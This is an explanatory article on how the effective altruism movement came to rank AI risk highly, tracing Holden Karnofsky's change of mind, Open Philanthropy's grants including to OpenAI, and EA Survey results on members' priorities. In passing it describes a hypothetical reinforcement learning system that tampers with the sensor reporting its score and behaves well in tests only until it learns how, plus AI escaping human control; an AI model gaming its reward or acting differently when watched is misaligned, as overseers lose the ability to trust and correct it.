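# How effective altruists discuss and prioritise AI risk, and what that does to funding and careers

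## What is effective altruism, and where does it discuss AI risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a loose international movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out where their money and time will do the most good, and then act on the answer. The name dates from 2012. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, staff of two young charities coined it when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

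The idea behind effective altruism is older than the name. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the idea from Singer to two organisations. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income.

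Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports EA, told AFP that the movement has three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which he called the most controversial. The list reflects two ideas. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts great weight on impartiality, the view that nobody counts for less because they live far away, belong to another species or have yet to be born. It also stresses that some ways of helping do a hundred times more good than others, so supporters look for neglected problems. GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. Factory farming takes in nearly 10 billion land animals a year in the US, but advocates against it have $97 million, while Americans give pet shelters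 about $5 billion a year. The US spends about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and $280 billion on counterterrorism.

Only the bednet figure estimates results. The other two compare spending with the size of a problem, which shows a gap but not that money would close it. The case for working on AI risk is of this weaker kind. AI risk here means the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, through loss of control, misuse or seizure of power.

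### Comparing whole problems

Effective altruists use the term *cause prioritisation* for comparing whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk. Most people pick a cause that interests them or matters to them personally. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Cause Prioritisation* warns that people who choose this way may pick a problem that is small, hard to make progress on or already being worked on by many others.

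The usual remedy is a test with three parts: scale, neglectedness and tractability. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving devised it, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours turned it into numbers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the parts as questions. How good would it be to solve the problem? How many people or dollars already go towards it? If that effort doubled, what fraction of the problem would disappear? (80,000 Hours says "solvability" for tractability.) Multiplied together, the three give the good that one more person does:

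good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel. Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying them.

For AI, supporters usually start with scale. *Effective altruism in depth* gives the standard argument, which begins with the leading companies trying to build AI that equals or beats people at every task. Various arguments and expert surveys suggest they will more likely than not succeed this century. Technological progress could then accelerate dramatically, and people might lose control of the systems, or a tiny elite might use them to concentrate power. Someone who thinks AI will stall below human level has no reason to consider the later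 steps, and someone who expects very capable systems to stay under human control and be widely shared can accept almost all of the argument without being alarmed.

How much is at stake depends on whom one counts. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that any action's long-run value should be judged mainly by its effect on such risks. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, or most, when choosing how to do good. 80,000 Hours takes that view, so it judges a problem's scale by what matters most for future generations.

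The argument for prioritising AI risk doesn't depend on longtermism if the risk is large. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to support the argument. If the chance is one in a million, the figure is about 8,000, and the argument depends mostly on the value of future generations.

Supporters consider AI risk neglected because only a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue human values, while hundreds of thousands or even millions work on making AI more powerful. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so a newcomer achieves more in a field with few people. 80,000 Hours adds that others must be ignoring the problem for bad reasons, since a field can also be empty because experts think it hopeless. Counting alignment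 researchers also misses some of the effort, because AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products do as customers ask. 80,000 Hours leaves this indirect work out of its count and lowers the problem's solvability score to compensate.

Tractability gets the least argument. *Effective altruism in depth* says that solving alignment will take advances in computer science, and it names a research centre at Berkeley and safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That shows people have found work to do, but the argument needs the stronger premise that an extra researcher makes catastrophe less likely (and does not, say, help a company build dangerous systems sooner). 80,000 Hours concedes that solvability is typically the hardest part to score. Its cautionary example is ageing, a vast problem that few people work on directly, partly because many scientists think it very hard to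 solve.

On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI risk would score 14 points if solving it cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. It scores about 5 more with three thousand people working on it, and would score another 4 if doubling their number solved 1% of the problem. The total of 23 means that one more person lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 30 million, which saves roughly 270 lives in expectation among people now alive. If a year's work costing $100,000 achieves that, it saves far more lives than spending the same money on bednets, which would save about 18. But nobody has measured how much of the problem doubling the workforce would solve. If it were only 0.01%, the year's work would save about three lives, fewer than the bednets unless one also counts future generations.

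Published rankings have been just as sensitive to assumptions. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* summarises ratings from 2016 in which 80,000 Hours put AI risk more than a thousand times ahead of health in developing countries under its baseline assumptions. 80,000 Hours also offered readers a quiz to vary those assumptions. It now advises against putting weight on absolute figures. It calls trade-offs such as the one between extinction risk and years of healthy life extremely uncertain, and admits that it does not fully explain its judgement calls because the reasoning is hard to make explicit.

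A reader who accepts the ranking anyway is practising *deference*, which means adopting a belief because someone they trust holds it, without checking the reasons. People often do this with their doctors. It becomes a problem when a hundred people repeat one person's estimate and a newcomer assumes that each of them reached it independently.

### The organisations and the places where people talk

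Four organisations come up constantly:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the main conferences and the EA Forum, and supports local groups.
- 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that tackle what it considers the most pressing problems.
- Rethink Priorities does research, including comparisons between causes and surveys of the movement itself.
- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grants on a large scale, mainly with the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

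The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the effective altruism (EA) movement but does not direct it, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). EA has no leader or spokesperson. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, said that AI safety, the work meant to reduce AI risk, currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that it would be false to equate EA with AI safety.

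Effective altruists discuss AI risk in several kinds of places, which differ mostly in who can join and how much an outsider can see.

| Kind of place | Examples | Who takes part | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conferences | EA Global and smaller regional events | Anyone may apply; organisers select | Many of the talks, none of the private meetings |
| Student groups and retreats | University EA and AI safety groups, reading courses, weekends away | Mostly students | Reading lists, little else |
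| Invitation-only meetings | Meta Coordination Forum, Summit on Existential Security | Senior people whom the organisers choose | Whatever the organisers publish afterwards |
| Online forums | EA Forum, LessWrong | Anyone with an account | Nearly everything, including votes and replies |
| Podcasts and career advice | 80,000 Hours | Any listener or reader; applicants for advice calls | Episodes and articles, not the calls |
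| Shared offices | Constellation in Berkeley | Resident organisations and their guests | Almost nothing |

Some organisations use several of these channels. 80,000 Hours publishes articles, gives one-to-one advice and, according to the encyclopedia entry *80,000 Hours*, has run a podcast since 2017. A student may hear an argument about AI there and then discuss it with an adviser from the same charity. Readers can still find a Forum post from years ago, with the objections posted under it, whereas a remark over lunch in a shared office may change somebody's career and leave no record. Outsiders who study the community will therefore know far more about its writing than about its conversations.

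### The rationalists next door

LessWrong belongs to the rationalists, a neighbouring movement that formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. The Standard reports that the two movements overlap heavily in membership. Both tend to reason in probabilities and believe that preventing human extinction should be a top priority, and the rationalists heavily influenced EA's focus on AI.

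Rationalists want to think more accurately, which carries no particular duty to give anything away, while effective altruists want to help others and think carefully as a means to that. Yudkowsky did not become alarmed about AI by comparing it with malaria, but within EA, AI risk has to compete, at least in principle, with bednets and cage-free egg campaigns. An effective altruist can find the rationalists' fears overblown and donate only to the charities GiveWell recommends. Because so many people belong to both groups, agreement between LessWrong and the EA Forum is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

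### Who counts as an effective altruist?

Effective altruism has no membership roll, so its size depends on who counts as a member. Giving What We Can has nearly 11,500 signatories in 120 countries, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). *Effective altruism in depth* refers to tens of thousands of people who apply the ideas, and advertises a newsletter with more than 60,000 subscribers. Giving What We Can defines the community as the people and organisations that use their resources to try to improve the world effectively, so someone could belong without knowing it or while denying it.

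The tests can diverge widely, as they do for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* notes that he signed the 10% pledge in 2010 as a graduate student and is still number 43 on the list. In WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, his co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls a car journey they spent as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. An anonymous 2025 EA Forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, adds that Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, shared a house with Karnofsky and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

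Yet Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and Karnofsky's wife, has said she does not identify with the terminology.

He signed the Giving What We Can pledge and has social ties to effective altruists, but he says he isn't one. His signature doesn't show what he then thought of AI, because in 2010 the pledge was about poverty in developing countries, and Giving What We Can only widened the wording to cover causes such as technological catastrophe in 2014. His denial is also hard to interpret. The label became a liability after Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, went to prison for fraud, and it now draws political attacks as well, so a person might drop it and keep all of the beliefs. One of his colleagues at Anthropic, who replied to the Forum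 post, identifies as an effective altruist, knows many others at the company who do, and considers Anthropic far more shaped by EA than almost any other large firm, though far less than actual EA organisations.

Every figure about "effective altruists" depends on who chose to call themselves one. People who disagree with the movement's priorities may leave and stop filling in its surveys, which shifts the average opinion even if nobody has changed their mind.

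### Selection and counterfactual effects

A pattern like that is a *selection effect*, meaning it comes from who joins or stays in a group, not from what the group does to them. It is easy to confuse with a *counterfactual effect*, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the event, advice or grant.

Suppose a university group plans a weekend retreat on AI risk. Forty students apply for twenty places, and the organisers draw lots. A year later, ten of the twenty who went are working in AI safety, as are eight of the twenty who lost the draw. The best estimate of the retreat's counterfactual effect is therefore two careers, and with groups this small, luck alone could explain the difference. Comparing those who went with students in general, of whom perhaps one in a hundred work in AI safety, would greatly overstate the effect, because all forty cared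 about the subject before they applied.

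## How did AI risk become one of the movement's main causes?

The evidence for how AI risk became a main cause comes from what people wrote at the time and what they later said had changed their minds, because nobody randomised who heard the case for it in the movement's early years. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, gave the fullest account. In 2012 he publicly declined to recommend the best-known AI-risk charity, but by 2016 he was steering Open Philanthropy towards the cause, and he explained both positions at length.

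### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year GiveWell started. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalls meeting people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who pointed him to Nick Bostrom's argument about existential risk. They and others in their circle also introduced him to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity that wanted the first superhuman AI to have goals compatible with human ones.

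GiveWell looked for programmes with proven results and room for more money, while the Institute asked donors to trust its preparations for AI that nobody had built yet. Karnofsky accepted the outline of the Institute's case, that extremely powerful AI seemed possible and would not necessarily share human values. He felt unqualified to assess the case further, so he looked at who endorsed the Institute and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He concluded that the experts probably had strong counter-arguments, although he didn't know what they were.

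Readers kept asking Karnofsky for his opinion, and he gave it in GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. A commenter, Paul Crowley, asked how even the best charity for people alive today could compete with one that slightly reduced existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with the point "if taken literally", but he had heard of no project that he expected to reduce the risk noticeably. It also bothered him that the arguments would sound equally good regardless of the facts about the world or about the people asking for money.

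Another commenter, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, compared the problem with voting. One vote in a swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and people don't usually think it absurd to vote. Suppose somebody had the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point:

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, which would save seven lives in expectation with seven billion people alive. Karnofsky answered that small probabilities didn't trouble him as long as he trusted the estimate. He objected to acting on a probability that nobody could estimate just because the claimed stakes were huge, a trap known as Pascal's mugging. Beckstead replied that people can decline to name a figure and still be confident that it exceeds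 some minimum. Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably set any minimum for the Institute's chance of success.

So by 2010 he had heard the case from able defenders and understood it, and he still wouldn't give.

Karnofsky looked more closely at the Institute in 2011, when more people were asking him about donating to it and GiveWell was planning GiveWell Labs, a project for ideas that couldn't meet its usual standard of proof, which later grew into Open Philanthropy. When Karnofsky (2011) asked the Institute's staff to lay out everything they were doing, they began with Vassar's plan for an expert panel on research into subjects such as diet. In a debate recorded by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute and one of the engineers behind Skype, quoted a Google developer who thought that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky. A year later, Karnofsky still thought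 the Institute was short of impressive endorsements.

### The 2012 critique

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely. The Institute hoped to work out a "Friendly" goal that a vastly superior machine could pursue to humanity's benefit. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the Institute switched on such a machine, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design and found it airtight. He reasoned that any small mistake in the goal, the proof or the machine's model of the world could be fatal, and that nobody would have tested the theory first.

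Karnofsky thought the Institute had missed a safer design, which he called a *tool*. A tool works out the best option and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it, as a driver does with a route from Google Maps. An *agent* makes the same calculation and then carries out the answer. He believed that nearly all software could run as a tool, that a very intelligent tool could help to solve the safety problem, and that the Institute had assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He also gave odds of over 90% that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical once people knew how AI had developed.

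His complaints about the organisation were just as severe. Its staff thought highly of their own rationality, but the organisation had few achievements against which anyone could check that opinion. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Although he turned down one charity, he called existential risk a relatively high-potential area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. He suggested that donors committed to the cause could set money aside until they found better organisations to support.

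One reader, in *Effective altruism* (2016), remembers Karnofsky's post becoming the most upvoted in LessWrong's history. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or wrong in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky later thought that MIRI had improved and had dealt with some of his criticisms. The improvement wasn't all due to his critique, because Muehlhauser had described, in a comment under the post, comprehensive changes that were already under way.

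### The summits of 2013 and 2014

In the summer of 2013, Leverage Research, a group that wanted to help the movement grow, hosted a week-long Effective Altruism Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Effective Altruism Summit: Day 1*, Holly Morgan described living in a house with 75 other effective altruists. Eight organisations introduced themselves, including Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and MIRI. Peter Singer spoke by Skype, followed by the billionaire Peter Thiel, who had funded some of the groups present, according to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit: Day 2*. Thiel argued that the world needed new technology more than it needed to spread existing technology.

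AI risk was part of the movement's first big gathering, though not yet a leading part. *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, a blog post from the following week, ranks the movement's causes roughly by size and visibility, based on one attendee's impression. Poverty comes first, followed by building the movement itself, the far future (which included AI risk), and animal suffering. The post also lists Karnofsky among those who thought that even people who care mostly about the far future might do more good by working on nearer goals.

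The summit led to at least one conversation, although an attendance list can't show whether anybody changed their mind. In January 2014 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to talk about existential risk. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) opens with Yudkowsky saying that most of what he knows of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject comes from the summit. Karnofsky later said this meeting helped persuade him that MIRI's staff didn't rely on infinitesimal probabilities, but expected to argue for chances of at least 1% or 10%. It is unclear how much of this he owed to the summit, since he had been interviewing and debating the Institute's people since 2011.

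The next year's summit was larger, and AI risk was more prominent. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), the invitation posted on LessWrong, said that rationality and existential risk reduction were part of the movement "more than ever". A follow-up, *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014), projected 175 attendees in Berkeley and especially welcomed newcomers. At the summit and the smaller retreat before it, MIRI (2014) gave four talks, joined a panel and held office hours. The organisers were now recruiting from LessWrong, whose readers already worried about AI, so the share of effective altruists concerned about it could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

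### *Superintelligence* and the missing rebuttal

By then Karnofsky had moved to San Francisco, where he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had no particular rebuttal to MIRI. Most weren't interested, or feared looking unserious if they raised the subject. In January 2014 his team began what it called a shallow investigation, a brief look to decide whether an area deserves more work. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents the results and describes it as plausible that people will build systems this century that can do many or even all of the cognitive tasks humans do. In June he wrote that researchers were probably neglecting AI risk, and that if so he hoped to make it a priority.

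Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. It argued at length that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

The book received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. No researcher he came across used Karnofsky's argument about tools and agents, which made him doubt that it explained the experts' lack of interest. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He had known the book's arguments for years, but its reception led to what he calls his most dramatic change of mind on the subject.

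Karnofsky then paused the investigation to wait for a conference to which Open Philanthropy planned to send representatives. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people worried about long-term risks. Karnofsky considered the open letter that followed too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. But since 2007 he had assumed that hidden counter-arguments existed, and the letter, reports from the conference and everything else he knew convinced him that they did not.

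Among the gatherings of these years, the evidence of an effect on a funder is strongest for the Puerto Rico meeting. Karnofsky said beforehand that he was uncertain, postponed a decision until the meeting, and afterwards named it as a major reason he changed his mind. The meeting probably didn't reverse his opinion, because his guess had already shifted the previous June.

Soon afterwards, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, most of the funding for a three-year programme of research grants. The gift gave Karnofsky a new worry, that the events that had convinced him might have convinced other donors too and the cause might no longer be neglected. During 2015 Open Philanthropy studied FLI's call for proposals and decided to co-fund it. It also hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FLI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, to map the field.

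### EA Global and the dispute with Vox

The summit's successor, EA Global, opened on Google's campus in Silicon Valley on 31 July 2015. HuffPost reported that it had over 400 attendees from more than 800 applications, compared with 60 people at the 2013 summit, and that Musk was among the speakers. Smaller events followed in Oxford and Melbourne.

The journalist Dylan Matthews agreed with the movement's aims but wrote in Vox that he left the conference worried. He said effective altruism had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty and was becoming a way to fund computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. More than one attendee had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He also found the movement self-congratulatory.

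In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that the people focused on AI were a minority, and listed four organisations that still worked mainly on poverty. They pointed out that just before the panel that troubled Matthews, the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy. They would not defend the "rounding error" remark, and argued that relieving poverty also helps future generations because healthier, better-educated people strengthen their economies. But they stood by the method behind the shift, writing that effective altruists should follow the search for the best ways to do good even where it leads somewhere unexpected.

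Neither side counted AI supporters, and both could have been right. Supporters could have been a growing minority of the movement and unusually numerous at a conference held in Silicon Valley. One commenter said, as neither side had, that many people who wouldn't give their own next donation to an AI charity would still want some of the world's money to go there. A second commenter agreed, arguing that a multi-billion-dollar industry should have somebody thinking about what happens if it succeeds. Matthews had heard people compare whole causes, but Hutchinson and her colleague answered mainly by saying what individuals worked on.

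The conference came too late to explain Karnofsky's change of mind, because he already believed by early 2015 that the risk was real.

### Karnofsky's reasons

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains how he changed his mind about AI risk. He had come to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise. In his view, AI researchers knew how to build current systems but had rarely thought about the long-term dangers, so their silence did not mean they had considered those dangers and dismissed them. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the subject more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

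This removes a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. If researchers haven't considered a question, their failure to rebut an argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Karnofsky still needed positive reasons to believe in the danger, and several that he gives involve the people who had been warning about it all along.

One reason Karnofsky changed his mind was technical. He had guessed that programmers would find tools easier to build than agents and would be able to follow a system's reasoning. Two methods that were then causing excitement made him doubt both guesses. *Deep learning* trains large networks of simple units on data, and *reinforcement learning* trains a system by rewarding it for good results. He came to think that reinforcement learning might produce an agent more easily than a tool, and that both methods made a system's workings very hard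 to inspect.

He also came to trust effective altruists more. Shulman's broad knowledge and critical reading impressed him, and he concluded that at least some people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had thought through almost every side of the issue. Several of the movement's organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than he had expected. Open Philanthropy's own research had also rated farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, two other causes the movement favoured, as outstanding.

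The last change was in how much Karnofsky thought good projects needed feedback. He had started out believing that people must try something, see how it goes and adjust. But in the history of philanthropy and science, he found more successes than he expected from people who had mostly just reasoned well. His favourite example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to reach conclusions, such as equal rights for women, that many contemporaries found repugnant. Karnofsky knew that people remember successes better than failures, but he didn't think this explained everything he had found.

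Karnofsky acknowledges that his changes of mind reinforced each other. The AI case raised his opinion of the community because its members had recognised something important early, and his higher opinion of the community made him more willing to believe its arguments about AI. This risks counting the same evidence twice. The organisations' staying power and the other two causes were separate evidence for trusting the community, although Open Philanthropy, which judged those causes, itself employed a number of effective altruists.

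### What Open Philanthropy did next

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that the cause would be a major priority that year. The case rested on *transformative AI*, which a companion post, *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, defines roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but thought the stakes were so high that even a modest chance mattered a great deal.

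His main reservation had long been tractability, because he assumed that any research done now would be useless by the time such systems existed. The 20-year estimate weakened this objection, and conversations about specific technical problems weakened it further. For example, a reinforcement learning system rewarded for a high score might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the score, and might behave well in tests only because it had not yet learned how to do so. Researchers could start on problems like this straight away.

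Karnofsky knew that he might be in an "echo chamber" made up of his closest technical advisers and effective altruists. Over the previous couple of months, Open Philanthropy had therefore asked 35 AI researchers outside its network for conversations, making a special effort to find sceptics. Twenty-five of these conversations took place, and the staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This is weak reassurance, because some prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk, most of those who did talk had given the subject little thought, and all were speaking to an organisation that planned to fund research in their field. The conversations changed Karnofsky's view only slightly.

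Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make, so Open Philanthropy's larger commitment was senior staff time. Dewey became the programme officer for AI risk. A year later, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) described to an audience how much senior staff time the subject still took up. Open Philanthropy also began to fund the growth of the effective altruism community, with Beckstead in charge. By then the critic and the commenter from 2010 were colleagues and shared a house.

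In March 2017, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced a far larger commitment of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with this broader proposal. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

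Open Philanthropy's staff valued the partnership with OpenAI more than the research the money would pay for. They reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, a laboratory at the forefront would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. The partnership could also make safety work more respectable and help Open Philanthropy get to know leading researchers. The staff had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

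Open Philanthropy also disclosed several personal ties to OpenAI, which received the money. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories that best met its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It says that it also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. The disclosure doesn't show that the ties determined the funding decision, but they gave OpenAI access to the funder that a laboratory without personal connections would have lacked.

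The board seat's effect is harder to establish. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Karnofsky said that part of the purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, and acknowledged that some people think the company has been bad for the world. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* points out that it is difficult to show that any one director changed what a board did. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership led to concrete differences at OpenAI.

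### Persuasion or proximity?

Karnofsky may have changed his mind because the arguments and the progress of AI persuaded him, or because he came to believe what the people around him believed. If the evidence persuaded him, his opinion should have shifted when new evidence arrived, and outsiders who saw the same evidence should have changed their minds too. If he was influenced by the people around him, his opinion should have followed theirs, while outsiders' views changed little.

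His years of scepticism are evidence against the simplest version of either explanation. From 2007 to 2012 he knew the arguments and spent time with people who believed them, yet at the end of that period he wrote the critique. His contact with them was looser then, however, and the move to San Francisco in 2013 does little to show which explanation is right, because it brought him closer to effective altruists and to AI researchers at the same time.

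The reception of *Superintelligence* is better evidence for persuasion. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to dismiss the book, but he could see from the public response that he was wrong, without relying on his friends' word. Russell, whom he regarded as a mainstream researcher, accepted the central problem. Contact with believers also didn't convert everyone. Thiel funded groups at the 2013 summit but used his talk there to call for more technology, and Matthews spent a weekend among believers and came away alarmed by them.

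Progress in AI seems to have mattered less to him than the book's reception. He lists deep learning and reinforcement learning among the secondary reasons, and says his timelines shortened in 2015, after he had accepted that the risk was real. The shorter timelines did more to make the risk a priority for him than to convince him of it.

Karnofsky calls his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He says Beckstead had exposed him to other people's views, while his other housemates were, like him, sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved. But people are poor judges of how their friends have influenced their opinions, and his account doesn't mention the ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed six months later. Loyalty to OpenAI can't explain his change of mind, because by his account he was convinced in early 2015 and the laboratory didn't launch until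 that December, though he may already have known people who went on to work there.

Persuasion therefore better explains why he stopped dismissing the risk. Proximity mattered more afterwards, because once he had decided that there were no outside experts, he relied on the people who had thought about the subject longest, many of whom he knew personally. The OpenAI grant fits this pattern most closely.

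Karnofsky's history can't show how thousands of others came to their views, and people who heard the same arguments and drifted away seldom wrote about it at length. His change of mind had unusual consequences because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few individuals great weight in choosing its causes. He says his shift from sceptic to advocate was a major reason it took on both AI risk and support for effective altruism. In the longer account, he added that readers who still held his old worldview, and saw no reason in his story to give it up, would not necessarily be unreasonable.

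## How highly do members and leaders rank AI risk?

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities and open to anyone, is the best source on how effective altruists rank AI risk. In the 2024 survey, AI risk tied with global health and poverty for top cause. People more involved in the movement ranked AI risk higher, and leaders of its organisations put more weight on the long-term future than ordinary members did.

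### What members said in 2024

About 1,850 people answered the survey, which asked them to rate how much priority each cause should get on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that roughly 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and roughly 70% rated global health and poverty that highly. AI risk received the highest rating from 35% of respondents, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Respondents could give several causes the top rating, so those 35% would not all choose AI risk if they had to pick one.

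Biosecurity, which covers pandemics and biological weapons, came next with 62%. About 55% rated animal welfare a top or near-top priority, 35% climate change and 19% mental health. People who rated AI risk highly also tended to agree that the very long-term future matters most and that projects with a small chance of a huge benefit are worth supporting. They tended to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

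The survey also asked people to divide the movement's resources between four categories. On average they gave 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to everything else. These add up to 105.9%. Rethink Priorities says it averaged each category over the people who answered for that category, so people who left "other" blank probably weren't counted as zeros. If everyone filled in the three main categories, the average for "other" with blanks counted as zeros would be 4.1%, and it would rise to 10.0% if only the roughly four in ten people who entered a figure were counted. In that case, the three main averages are sound and the one for "other" is too high.

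The longtermist category includes other global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, and people can worry about AI without being longtermists, so its share is not a figure for AI. Still, David Moss, one of the survey's authors, pointed out that people who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as much to the category as others did. In a smaller survey around the start of 2024, about 600 respondents were asked about AI directly. On average, they allocated 23.2% of resources to it, less than to global health and development (29.7%) but more than to farm animals (18.7%) or all other existential risks together (16.0%).

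Engagement predicted respondents' answers better than age, gender or the year they joined. Respondents rated their own engagement on a five-point scale, and those in the top two levels counted as highly engaged. Highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while the rest allocated 29.7% and 45.8%.

*EA Survey 2019 Series* warns that the survey leans towards people who subscribe to the movement's own media. Someone who signed a giving pledge years ago and donates to malaria charities may never see the questionnaire. The people most likely to see it also rank AI risk highest, so the survey probably overstates the priority given to AI risk among everyone who might count as an effective altruist.

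### The trend since 2015

Global poverty had a clear lead in 2015, in the first survey that asked about causes. It was still well ahead in 2017, when 41% of 1,450 respondents chose it as their top priority. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020. Ratings for climate change, mental health and nuclear security then fell, while those for AI risk and animal welfare kept rising, as they had since the survey first included them. By 2022 AI risk had roughly caught up with global poverty.

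Part of the rise came from changes in who answered. Highly engaged respondents, who rate AI higher, made up 44% of the sample in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. That shift would have raised the average even if nobody had changed their mind. It doesn't explain the whole rise, because AI's rating went up among both the more and the less engaged over those years.

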